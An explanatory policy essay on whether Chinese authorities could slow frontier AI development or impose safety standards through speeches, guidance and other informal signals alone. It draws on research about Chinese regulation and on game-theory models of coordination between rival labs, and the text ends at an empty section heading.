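# Could Beijing slow down or set safety standards for Chinese AI developers through signalling alone?

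## What would signalling alone mean, and who sends the signals?

Chinese officials often steer companies before they write a law. A leader gives a speech, a ministry calls executives to a meeting, or the cabinet publishes a loosely worded document, and officials expect firms to work out what to change. A signal here is a message from the state about what it wants, with no new binding rule, licence decision or penalty attached. Signalling alone means that firms change course in response to signals only, without the state doing anything stronger.

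Whether signalling alone could work on the companies that build China's most advanced AI models became a practical question in 2026. During June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (those working at or near the highest capability available) said that safety might require slower development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for a slowdown. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) trace these events in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* and note Amodei's caveat that America's lead over China limits how far it can slow. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't.

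All of that rests on the claim that China won't slow, which confuses whether Chinese leaders want a slowdown with whether they could get one by asking. If a signal from Beijing were enough, a Chinese slowdown could come within weeks and without legislation, and another signal could end it just as quickly. If a signal isn't enough, any promise of restraint that Chinese leaders make abroad needs enforcement at home.

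In public, at least, Chinese officials don't want a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered the American calls by saying that fear-mongering would only disrupt global AI governance. But Sheehan and Zhuang find that the official anger was mostly about how Amodei wrote about China, and they report that some influential people in Chinese AI policy circles have taken an interest in slowing down. Singer, in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), thinks the official position could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. So it would help to know beforehand what a request from Beijing would achieve.

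### From speeches to fines

Officials can tell a firm what they want in many ways, which differ mainly in how much trouble the firm faces if it does nothing.

A leader's speech is the mildest signal. In 2025 Xi Jinping warned a study session of the Politburo, a body of the Party's most senior officials, that AI could bring unprecedented risks (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025). The warning did not require firms to do anything. Less senior leaders send such messages too. In September 2026 the minister of state security published an essay on six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, just as Beijing was rejecting a slowdown (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Chinese business readers follow these remarks closely. *How to Read China's Unwritten Rules and Regulations*, published in The Diplomat,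 compares fintech news and finds that Chinese-language articles are far more likely to mention a senior official than articles for Western readers, even between Caixin's own Chinese and English editions.

State-media commentary can single out a target for criticism. The *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script". In the same newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. A Chinese executive could reasonably conclude from this coverage that it was a bad time to praise a slowdown.

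A guiding opinion is a formal document that sets goals and leaves ministries, local governments and firms to choose most of the means. The Party and the cabinet issued guidelines of this kind on 9 October 2026. According to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026), the guidelines called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", as well as breakthroughs in core AI technology and a larger supply of computing power. A developer could therefore cite them to justify either greater caution or faster development.

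Companies make voluntary pledges themselves, so a pledge is evidence about state signalling only if officials prompted it. Around the time that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, sixteen companies announced safety commitments much like those that developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul the year before.

Window guidance is more pointed because a regulator gives it privately to particular firms, usually without putting it in writing. The term comes from banking. *Out of the window?*, which treats it as another name for "moral suasion" or "jawboning", examines how China's central bank and banking regulator used it to push lenders towards green projects and away from heavy polluters. Parts of the state have tried to curb informal steering. Caixin Global's *China to End Verbal Guidance to Regulate Stock Market* (2018) reports that the Shanghai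 Stock Exchange said in November 2018 that it would give up window guidance so that investors would know what to expect. In May 2018, the State Council set detailed requirements for the documents that officials use to regulate without legislating, a step that Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, describes as a clampdown on guidance.

Officials still steered companies in private. In the summer of 2026, commerce ministry officials held closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, according to three unnamed people cited by Reuters in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nobody reported an instruction, so these meetings may have been closer to consultation than to window guidance.

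In a summons (*yuetan*), regulators call in a firm's managers for a formal talk and tell them to correct a problem. A national campaign against misconduct in AI services began in April 2026. In its first stage, officials in Guangdong province combined summonses with technical patrols and on-site supervision, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

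A recommended standard is a technical text that no law directly obliges firms to follow. After the government issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023, the standards committee TC260 wrote security requirements that gave developers a clearer way to comply. Following them was formally optional, but a firm that ignored them had to find another way to satisfy the regulator.

A draft rule shows firms what the state may soon require. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they plan to ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI, as Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. But later versions of a rule can be milder. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively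 impossible. Scholars published objections, companies (Baidu in particular) lobbied quietly, and the July version was milder. Firms that remember this may see a draft as negotiable.

A binding rule changes the legal position. Under rules the government introduced on 15 July 2026, providers of AI companions, chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction, must remind users to stop after more than two hours of continuous use, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). A licence decision goes further because officials can withhold something a particular firm needs. In 2020 they suspended the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is a filing system for generative AI services, which admitted 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. A fine, such as the $2.8 billion penalty Alibaba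 received in 2021 for monopolistic practices, is furthest from signalling.

### Where signalling alone ends

Signalling alone means trying to influence firms without changing their legal duties. It includes speeches, private instructions, summonses and even draft rules, but not rules in force, refused approvals or fines.

Even when Beijing only sends signals, its existing powers affect how firms interpret them. The Diplomat describes a recurring pattern in which officials let a new industry grow with few rules, give informal guidance when firms misbehave, and impose strict formal rules if the guidance fails. Online peer-to-peer lending went through the whole cycle and effectively ceased to exist after formal rules came in 2019. Firms that know this history will read even fairly gentle language as a threat. This still counts as signalling alone, which excludes new enforcement but not firms'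 memory of past enforcement.

Compliance with a summons issued during a crackdown is weak evidence that signalling alone works. In the first stage of the 2026 campaign, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. A developer that changed its conduct after a summons that spring had many recent penalties to consider as well as the summons itself. AI compliance in 2026 more generally calls for the same caution, because enforcement of the binding rules intensified that year, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

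### The senders

Eight bodies, or groups of bodies, send most of the signals that matter here:

- The Party centre, meaning the top leadership around Xi, sets the direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into policy documents and instructions to ministries.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) started with internet content and now also regulates data, algorithms and public AI services.
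- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software, and so deals with carmakers as well as technology firms.
- The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls, and led the 2026 meetings on foreign access to models.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition and pricing law, and imposed the Alibaba fine.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state planner. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up.
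- The National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA) approves video games for release.
- TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes technical requirements for AI and has close ties to the CAC.

These bodies compete and have different aims. Singer and Sheehan explain that officials gauge a ministry's influence partly by the order of signatures on major regulations. The NDRC, whose main business is economic growth, signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five others. A request to train fewer or smaller models would conflict with much of what the NDRC is meant to promote, so it would probably have to come from the Party centre to be convincing. The foreign ministry, which delivered the September rebuff, doesn't regulate AI developers, and its remarks are a poor guide to what firms are hearing in private.

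### The developers

Some of China's leading models come from large internet platforms, including Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Yuanbao) and Baidu (Ernie Bot). These companies earn most of their income from other businesses, such as shopping, video, games and advertising, so officials can put pressure on them through those businesses.

The main start-ups are DeepSeek (which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes GLM) and MiniMax. They have fewer side businesses to lose, but the state can still put pressure on them. Provincial authorities reportedly screened DeepSeek's prospective investors in 2025, and some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports.

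Release policy does not follow this division. Most Chinese labs publish open weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), so anyone can download a model's parameters (the learned numbers that make it work) and run or modify it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have some open-weight models and some closed ones. For a regulator, the difference mostly affects timing. A company can switch off a closed model after launch, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a signal about an open model has to arrive before its launch.

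### What Beijing might ask for

Chinese leaders could ask these companies to adopt a safety standard, restrict releases or slow down, and a company might readily agree to one of these but resist another.

A safety standard is a shared requirement for testing, documenting or limiting models before or after release. It is the least disruptive request for a firm to meet, since a team can run tests and write reports while the next model trains. It is also the easiest to meet through symbolic compliance, in which a firm does the visible part of what officials ask and leaves its conduct mostly unchanged. This is hard to rule out when the evidence comes from the regulator. The CAC said in September 2026 that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). An outsider can't tell from such a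 statement how much changed inside the companies.

A release restriction limits who may use or download a finished model. Outsiders can check much of it by seeing whether the weights are available for download. The restriction hurts a firm's foreign business, and how much depends on the details. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the October draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through programming interfaces, which let foreign customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers. Chinese legal experts proposed broader restrictions at a roundtable in May 2026. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would face a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models from public release or confine them to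 domestic use.

A slowdown reduces the pace or scale of training new frontier models, and a pause stops that training for a time. State Council officials already talk about the pace of AI, but they mean how fast factories and offices adopt it, not how fast developers train models. In guidelines from October 2026, they ask for careful management of the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI use in labour-intensive industries, as Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports.

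Officials would also find it harder to spell out a request for slower training. In the interview with Singer, Leicht points out that American companies have yet to agree on whether a paced frontier means a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on computing power, or a different split of resources between running current models and building new ones. A Chinese lab told only to "slow down" would have to guess which of these officials meant, without being able to see what its rivals had guessed. Slowing down would also mean giving up far more than the staff time a safety report takes, so a lab's record of signing up to standards is a poor predictor of whether it would leave its chips idle if asked.

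## How do Chinese firms read vague guidance?

Many Chinese companies are used to working out what officials want from unclear documents, and how likely anyone is to check. An AI lab would be in the same position if it had to guess what Beijing meant by "slow down".

### Grey, black and red directives

Many of Beijing's instructions are quite clear, though. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, studied 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Party's Central Office issued between 1978 and 2017. She calls a directive grey if it is unclear about what is allowed or openly encourages experiments, black if it clearly endorses something, and red if it clearly forbids something.

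Her examples suggest how people respond to each kind of directive. In 1979 a grey directive neither approved nor banned factories owned by rural collectives, and urged local governments to find solutions suited to local conditions. Some officials experimented cautiously. After the factories did well, a black directive endorsed them in 1984, and their number jumped nationwide. In 2011 a red directive capped China's annual water use at 670 billion cubic metres. The government divided the cap into quotas for regions, industries and products, and judged officials partly on whether they met them.

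So a firm that sees a grey directive can experiment on a small scale, knowing that leaders may change their minds. A black directive is a reason to invest quickly, since local officials will want to show results. After a red one, a firm should expect the officials it deals with to enforce the limit, because their careers may depend on it.

To classify thousands of documents consistently, Ang read more than 190 of them closely and listed 184 words that indicate a directive's type. "Explore" and "gradually" suggest a grey directive. A computer program scored each document by how often such words appeared, and a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, set the cut-offs between categories. It classed 23% of the documents as grey, 20% as black and 14% as red. The other 43% were neutral, mostly routine notices about matters such as meetings and new committees. Clear directives (black and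 red) therefore outnumbered unclear ones (grey), contrary to the usual picture of Chinese policymaking.

But the usual picture is accurate for new industries, which include AI, e-commerce and ride-hailing. In this category, 59% of directives were grey, the highest share of any of the 22 policy areas. Only 9% were red, and none were red during Xi's first five years. Red directives were most common in public security (28%) and in banking and securities (27%). Among document types, only 8% of opinions were red, compared with 28% of laws and regulations.

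Ang's data end in 2017, before the crackdown on internet platforms, and don't cover speeches or private instructions. She also gives each document a single label, although one document can have competing aims, as the October 2026 guidelines did in calling for both safer AI and faster breakthroughs. She studied what Beijing wrote, not how companies reacted. Still, technology companies have a lot of experience with permissive guidance. If leaders asked for slower training in the usual language of an industrial guideline, labs would probably take it as permission to carry on.

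### Cues beyond the wording

When the wording settles little, a firm can look at who sent the message and what else officials are doing.

The sender's rank is an obvious cue, but it can mislead. In June 2020 Li Keqiang, then premier and the Party's second-ranking leader, praised street vendors as a source of jobs, and local governments across the country immediately began promoting street stalls. Ito, Lim and Zhang recount in *Remembering Li Keqiang* that the *Beijing Daily* and the *People's Daily* soon published articles warning against too many stalls. Officials who had quickly followed the premier had backed a policy that Xi reportedly opposed. Repetition is therefore a useful cue, because one leader's remark may reflect only his own view, while a message that several Party and government bodies repeat for months probably has the leadership's support.

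It also matters whether officials name a company, because each platform can hope that criticism of "some platforms" is aimed at another one. In Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes how the market regulator announced in one sentence, on Christmas Eve 2020, that it was investigating Alibaba. The company's shares fell more than 13% the next day. They rose when the regulator fined it $2.8 billion four months later.

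A firm can infer from a deadline when officials are likely to check, and from recent punishments of similar firms what might happen if they find a problem. It also has to consider whether obeying one set of officials would annoy another. A provincial government with slow growth may not welcome a production cut, even if a ministry in Beijing has asked for it.

These cues tend to appear together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. A senior leader who cares about a problem will probably mention it often, and regulators who notice will start naming and punishing companies.

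### The people who interpret the message

Large companies employ government-relations staff to find out what officials mean and to pass the company's requests back to them. In a review of *High Wire*, Zhang's book on the regulation of technology companies, Yan (2025) reports that some firms hired retired officials to lobby for them and others offered jobs to officials' relatives. Retired officials can be useful partly because they know which of their former colleagues' requests are serious.

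The Party also has its own organisations inside firms. In state-owned enterprises the Party committee helps decide major business questions, but in private companies its formal role is closer to spreading Party policy and encouraging the firm to obey the law. Yan's claim that companies in China now have to set up a Party branch that directly controls their major operations and decisions is therefore too strong for private companies. The committee's practical influence there probably depends on who sits on it. If the founder or a senior executive is a member, a message from the Party may reach the people who allocate computing power without passing through the government-relations office. The state can also hold "golden shares", which are small stakes with special rights. Yeo, in another review of *High Wire*, mentions them as a way for the CAC, the internet regulator, to intervene in how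 companies are run.

Industry associations are another channel. Many have close ties to a ministry, and they can circulate a draft pledge or standard to all their members at once. A firm then has some idea of what its competitors are being told, which it wouldn't get from a private meeting with a regulator.

Some guidance that reaches firms this way isn't vague. Yan recalls from research in China more than a decade ago that Party propaganda officials sent daily censorship instructions to the mobile phones of staff at online services. Many of the companies kept a police room in their offices, and the police could cut off a service by unplugging its broadband connection. Internet companies therefore have staff and routines for acting on orders about content. To act on a request to limit dangerous capabilities, they would need different staff, and the government would need officials who could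 judge their answers.

### Zhang's regulatory cycle

Even a well-connected firm can struggle to predict enforcement, because Chinese regulators may leave a problem alone for years and then act all at once. Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, attributes this mainly to leaders' lack of information. China's top leaders are powerful but are generalists who depend on regulators for information. While leaders are promoting innovation, regulators avoid tough action that might hurt growth, and news of problems is slow to reach the top. Companies take advantage by lobbying senior leaders and exploiting gaps between agencies. Censorship makes it harder for unhappy customers or workers to draw attention to harm.

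Problems grow until they look like a threat to stability. Then the leadership steps in, regulators at every level rush to help, and the courts do little to restrain them. Zhang tells Hendrix that regulators "either do very little or do too much". They hold back until they are sure what the leaders want, then go too far, partly to prove their loyalty. News of the economic damage also reaches leaders slowly, so they may keep going for too long and then reverse suddenly. The campaign against internet platforms lasted about 18 months before leaders signalled in early 2022 that they would ease off. Zhang sees a similar pattern in China's Covid controls, which ended almost overnight.

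A firm that expects this cycle has good reason to ignore some signals. During a lax period, an official may complain only to protect himself from blame, and a firm that obeys will lose customers to rivals that don't. But once the leadership seems to have changed its mind, the firm has reason to do more than anyone has asked, because nobody can tell it how much is enough and being slightly too strict is far less harmful than being made an example of. Zhang describes aligning business plans with the leaders' agenda as an important form of self-protection.

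Uneven enforcement may also be deliberate. In an interview published by the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026), a scholar of Chinese governance argues that firms feel pressure to comply when they don't know when enforcement will come. The scholar doesn't recommend uneven enforcement, because it also makes policy less predictable and weakens trust in formal institutions. But it would still appeal to a government that wants to rely on signals, because regulators can influence many firms while punishing only a few.

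The main criticism of the cycle is that it makes the platform campaign look temporary. Creemers (2023) argues in *The Great Rectification* that the campaign pursued six policy goals, including managing economic risks and keeping control of content, and was meant to reshape the sector. A commentary published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, rejects the word "crackdown" because it implies that normality will return. On this view, China's new approach to governing large technology companies will evolve but won't be reversed.

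If Zhang is right, a firm that can wait out the harsh phase may get much of its freedom back, but if her critics are right, it will only delay having to adapt. Both seem partly right about what followed 2020, because the burst of investigations ended but many of the new rules and powers remained. Zhang wrote in 2022 that it was too early to know whether the changes would last.

Yeo's model is also better at explaining a swing afterwards than at predicting one. She leaves open whether generative AI will shift from a loose period to a harsh one, and leaves the conditions that would cause such a shift to future research. An AI company therefore can't use the model to tell whether the current signals are the last mild ones before a campaign.

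### Conflicting demands from Beijing and the provinces

Firms also answer to local officials, who may want something different from the central government. *Whose Call to Answer* (Luo, Wang and Zhang, 2017) studied what happened when central agencies issued guidelines on corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports, in which companies describe their social and environmental conduct. At the time, some provincial governments cared mainly about short-term economic growth.

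The study followed companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2008 to 2011. It covered around 2,000 firms, of which 584 issued reports, according to a summary by HKUST, a Hong Kong university. Firms in provinces that put a high priority on growth wrote poorer reports. In provinces with a lower priority on growth, large firms with links to the central government published reports sooner and to a higher standard. In growth-focused provinces, these firms still published early, but their reports were worse.

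A quick, thin report let a company close to the central government show Beijing that it had responded to the guidelines without giving up the growth that local officials wanted. Luo, in *Ambiguous Leadership Undermines Compliance*, explains that such companies felt the conflict between central and local demands most sharply because both levels of government were watching them. Some were partly state-owned, and others had chief executives who held central government positions. Provincial and city officials could influence their loans and supplies, and could even shut their plants temporarily.

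The central government made matters worse by saying that growth was "not the only target". Local officials took this to mean that growth was still very important. If leaders asked AI companies to be safer and also to catch up with America, they would similarly invite the companies to conclude that catching up was still very important.

The researchers measured reports, and a company that behaves badly can still write a good one. But the better reports are useful evidence about signalling, because well-connected firms did more than the minimum even though enforcement of the guidelines was weak, at least where local priorities did not get in the way. The guidelines asked only for a document, though, and most companies in the sample didn't publish one.

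### What changed when inspectors kept coming back

Local protection can weaken binding rules as well as guidelines. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) examines air pollution by firms in six industries, including chemicals, paper and power generation, using 16,870 annual observations of individual firms from 2014 to 2018. Automatic monitors measured three pollutants at factory chimneys, so the environment ministry in Beijing had good information about which firms broke the limits. But the ministry left punishment largely to city environmental bureaus, which depended on city governments for funding and management.

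Before central inspections took hold, the firms that mattered most to a city's economy broke the rules most often. The researchers compared firms in the same province and industry, allowing for each firm's total output. Between 2014 and 2016, each additional percentage point of a city's industrial output went with roughly 7% more violations. (The paper's text gives 0.07%, but the coefficient in its model implies about 7%.)

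In 2016 and 2017 the central government sent inspection teams to every province in mainland China, for about a month each. The campaign punished around 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held more than 18,000 officials accountable. Afterwards Beijing announced that inspections would become routine. In the data for 2017 and 2018, the biggest contributors no longer committed more violations than other firms. Shen, Wang and Zhang add in a 2025 version of their study that influential firms had received fewer penalties before the inspections, and that this gap also narrowed.

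Laoganma, which makes a popular chilli sauce, shows how the inspections changed a firm's position. The local government had taken over responsibility for the company's pollution and signed a contract limiting what the environmental bureau could do. Inspectors arrived in April 2017 and received 19 complaints about its greasy fumes in three days. They called the company in four times that year. City officials then pressed it to act quickly, and in November the provincial environment department set a deadline. Laoganma reportedly solved the problem by changing its technology and relocating its factory. Several of these steps were only talks, but the company now knew that the local government couldn't protect it.

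The study shows only that large contributors no longer had extra violations, which could happen even if total pollution didn't fall. Inspectors had visited every province by September 2017, so there were no uninspected provinces to compare with in 2018. Xi's anti-corruption campaign was under way in the same years and may have made local officials less willing to protect firms. Even so, the results fit the idea that firms behave better between crackdowns if they expect another one.

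Repeated campaigns can also discourage firms from investing in compliance. Local officials have sometimes told factories to stop production during a campaign even after the factories had paid for pollution controls. A firm that sees this happen to a neighbour has reason to think that complying won't protect it.

### When leaders seem to disagree

Sometimes China's top leaders send the conflicting messages. At a conference on state-owned enterprises in July 2016, Xi called for "stronger, better and bigger" state firms, while Li Keqiang told them to slim down and follow the laws of the market. Ito and colleagues tried to measure how far the two men differed over time, and whether companies invested less when they differed more.

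Researchers collected 5,184 texts about Xi's speeches and activities and 3,537 about Li's. They chose a few seed words for each end of a scale, such as "state-owned" and "strengthen" for the state end and "private" and "start-up" for the market end. Software scored other words by how closely they related to the seed words, and used these scores to place each text on the scale. Xi's texts averaged 0.24, on the state side, and Li's averaged −0.36, on the market side. The difference was greatest in 2016 and 2017 and narrowed during Xi's second term.

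The researchers then looked at more than 41,000 quarterly observations of listed manufacturers. State-owned firms tended to invest less in the quarter after the gap between the leaders widened. The estimate for private firms was also negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and the same was true of all firms together. So the paper's headline finding, a "substantial decline" in investment, applies only to state-owned firms. Even there the evidence weakens once the researchers account for factors such as sales and economic growth. They describe the result as an association and don't claim to have proved that the leaders' differences caused the fall.

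It makes sense that state-owned firms would react most, because their managers pay close attention to national policy. China's leading AI developers are mostly private, so the study is weak evidence about how they would respond to mixed messages. But it does suggest that contradictory signals from top leaders may lead a firm to postpone a decision rather than choose which leader to follow.

### Four kinds of response

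Real compliance means that a firm changes the conduct that officials care about. The clearest example is the fall in excess pollution by large firms, but officials had to inspect and punish firms to achieve it. Firms improved their CSR reports without much enforcement, but doing so cost far less than cleaning up a factory. Real compliance with a signal alone therefore seems most likely when the request is cheap to meet and no other powerful official objects.

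Firms are more likely to comply only symbolically when something visible will satisfy whoever sent the signal and they have a strong reason not to change anything else. The well-connected companies in growth-focused provinces did this by publishing early but poor reports. Symbolic compliance can be hard to spot at first, because a firm that intends to comply properly will also start by making an announcement.

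Overcompliance means doing more than officials asked. The local governments that rushed to promote street stalls did something like this, and Zhang explains why a company might do it once a campaign seems close. An AI developer might, for instance, withdraw a model when officials only wanted more testing. That could look like a success for signalling, but the firm would be responding to the risk of punishment and might relax again when the risk fell.

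When a firm puts off a decision until the message is clearer, what it does in the meantime depends on what it was already doing. Manufacturers that haven't built a new plant can wait by not building it, which may be why investment fell when Xi and Li seemed to disagree. An internet platform waits by continuing to grow when regulation is lax. An AI lab with a training run under way would probably wait by letting it finish.

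## When can a signal coordinate rivals, and when does it need a penalty?

An AI lab may keep training after a request to slow down because it doubts that its rivals will slow down too. A signal might remove that doubt, but this helps only if the lab would rather slow down alongside its rivals than get ahead of them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats doubt about rivals and the desire to get ahead of them as separate problems.

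### A two-firm game

Suppose two firms must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. A firm that slows down alone loses customers to the other and gets 0. These illustrative numbers represent everything a firm cares about, including profit and safety.

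The remaining number is what a firm gets by racing while its rival slows. If it is 3, each firm does best by matching the other. If its rival slows, a firm gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing; if its rival races, it gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable, meaning neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone.

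Let p be the probability a firm assigns to its rival slowing. Slowing is then worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. A public signal can lead both firms to slow, without rewarding or punishing either, by making each confident enough that the other will.

Now suppose that a firm gets 5 if it races while its rival slows. It then does better by racing whether its rival slows (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Both firms therefore race and get 2, when they could have had 4 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and so is a price war if each carmaker gains by cutting prices whatever the others charge. A signal fails here even if everyone believes it, because a firm that expects its rival to slow still does better by racing.

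McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tested whether a bare statement of the law affects people differently in different games. They asked 361 people to imagine a dispute over a cat, in which each side could insist on keeping it or give in. Some participants learned that the law favoured the other person, but everyone learned that the police and courts would do nothing. In one version, the cat would disappear and might die if both sides insisted, so giving in was the better response to someone who would insist. The statement of law cut the share of people who insisted in that version from 44% to 27%. In a prisoner's dilemma version, where insisting was always the better choice for each person, the share barely changed, from 66% to 64%.

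These were imaginary choices, and a statistical test of whether the law's effect differed between the two versions was inconclusive. The cat dispute also isn't a stag hunt, since each person wants to do the opposite of what the other does. But the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that in a prisoner's dilemma, a rival's promise to cooperate is worthless because the speaker has no reason to keep it, even if the listener believes it. In a stag hunt, the speaker does have a reason to keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann still doubted such promises, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also like the other hunter to go after the stag, and so could make the same promise. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge this problem but suspect that talking would still help a good deal. A request from the state should be more believable than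 a rival's promise, since officials usually gain nothing by tricking one firm into falling behind another.

### Adding a penalty

Officials can change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by punishing firms that race. A firm responds to the expected penalty, x, which is the chance that officials catch it multiplied by the size of the punishment. The firm's payoff for racing is then 5 − x if its rival slows down and 2 − x if its rival also races.

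If x, the penalty for racing, is below 1, racing is still better whatever the rival does, so a signal does nothing. If x is between 1 and 2, a firm that expects its rival to slow prefers to slow, because 5 − x is less than 4. A firm that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, because 2 − x is more than 0. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so a signal can work. If x is above 2, slowing is better whatever the rival does. Firms then need to know about the penalty, but they don't need a signal about what their rivals will do.

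When the expected penalty x is between 1 and 2, slowing is still worth 4p and racing is worth 2 + 3p − x, where p is how likely the firm thinks its rival is to slow. The firm therefore slows when p is above 2 − x. With an expected penalty of 1.5, it slows if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. With a penalty of 1.1, it would have to be more than 90% sure.

| What the firm and its rival do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with an expected penalty of 1.5 |
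| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The firm slows, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm races, its rival slows | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

If officials catch only 20% of the firms that race, they need a fine of 7.5 to produce an expected penalty of 1.5, which is more than a firm could make by racing, even against a slower rival. Confiscating the full 5 would give an expected penalty of only 1, which isn't quite enough to make a signal useful. If officials caught half of the firms that raced, a fine of 3 would be enough. So regulators who see little of what firms do must threaten to take away something worth more than the profits from disobeying, such as a firm's permission to operate its other products.

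### Public and private messages

When the outcome depends on what firms expect of each other, it matters who else has heard the message. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Political scientist Michael Chwe's *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015) illustrates this with people who each want to join a march, but only if a million others do. If each heard about the march privately, they might all stay home because nobody would know whether the others had heard.

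Window guidance is a weak way to coordinate rivals, because a lab can't tell whether the others got the same private call. A public announcement solves this problem, and so does a meeting with all the rivals in the room, because only the firms involved need common knowledge. If the expected penalty is above 2, private guidance is enough, since a firm will slow down whatever it thinks its rivals will do.

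Chwe describes Eric Arias's study of a radio-style soap opera against domestic violence in rural Oaxaca, Mexico. The programme didn't significantly change the attitudes of people who listened to it on a CD player at home, but it did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings. Chwe thinks this is because each listener knew that others were listening too. People who heard it together may also have discussed it more, and changing attitudes in a village is very different from changing a company's investment plans.

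McAdams and Nadler argue that a law can coordinate people without sanctions only if it is clear and public, and if nothing else leads them to expect a different outcome. Drivers may obey a bystander who directs traffic after the lights fail, because each can see that the others see the hand signals and none of them wants a crash. But existing habits often lead people to expect a different outcome. Most AI developers are used to racing, so each would probably expect the others to continue unless Beijing's request was unusually clear.

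### When the threat does the work

A firm may obey a signal because it expects to be punished later if it doesn't. Suppose it thinks there is a 25% chance that officials will follow a signal with a crackdown, that a crackdown would have an 80% chance of catching it, and that the penalty would be 7.5. The expected penalty is then 1.5, even though officials have only talked. If the firm comes to think that a crackdown is only 10% likely, the expected penalty drops to 0.6 and the same signal has no effect. A government can therefore rely on signals for a while after a crackdown, but they become less effective each time firms ignore one and nothing happens.

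*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) presents a model in which polluters join voluntary agreements because the government might otherwise pass a law. Such an agreement results from the threat of legislation, though it can look like a success for persuasion.

Seeing a similar firm punished can make the threat more believable. *Punish One, Teach a Hundred* studies how companies responded after Chinese authorities punished listed state-owned companies for fraudulent loan guarantees. Other state-owned companies in the same place cut their own guarantees more than private companies nearby did. They also cut them more than state-owned companies elsewhere, which had access to the same news. Punishing a state-owned firm might therefore not worry China's AI developers much, but punishing one of their direct competitors probably would.

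Publicity can itself be a punishment. *Strategic Public Shaming* (Zhang, 2018) found that when the NDRC, the state planner, enforced competition law, its decisions about publicising investigations depended on how cooperative the firm was. The share prices of the firms it exposed fell. A public warning can therefore both coordinate rivals and hurt the named firm, which makes it hard to tell afterwards why firms obeyed.

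### What the game leaves out

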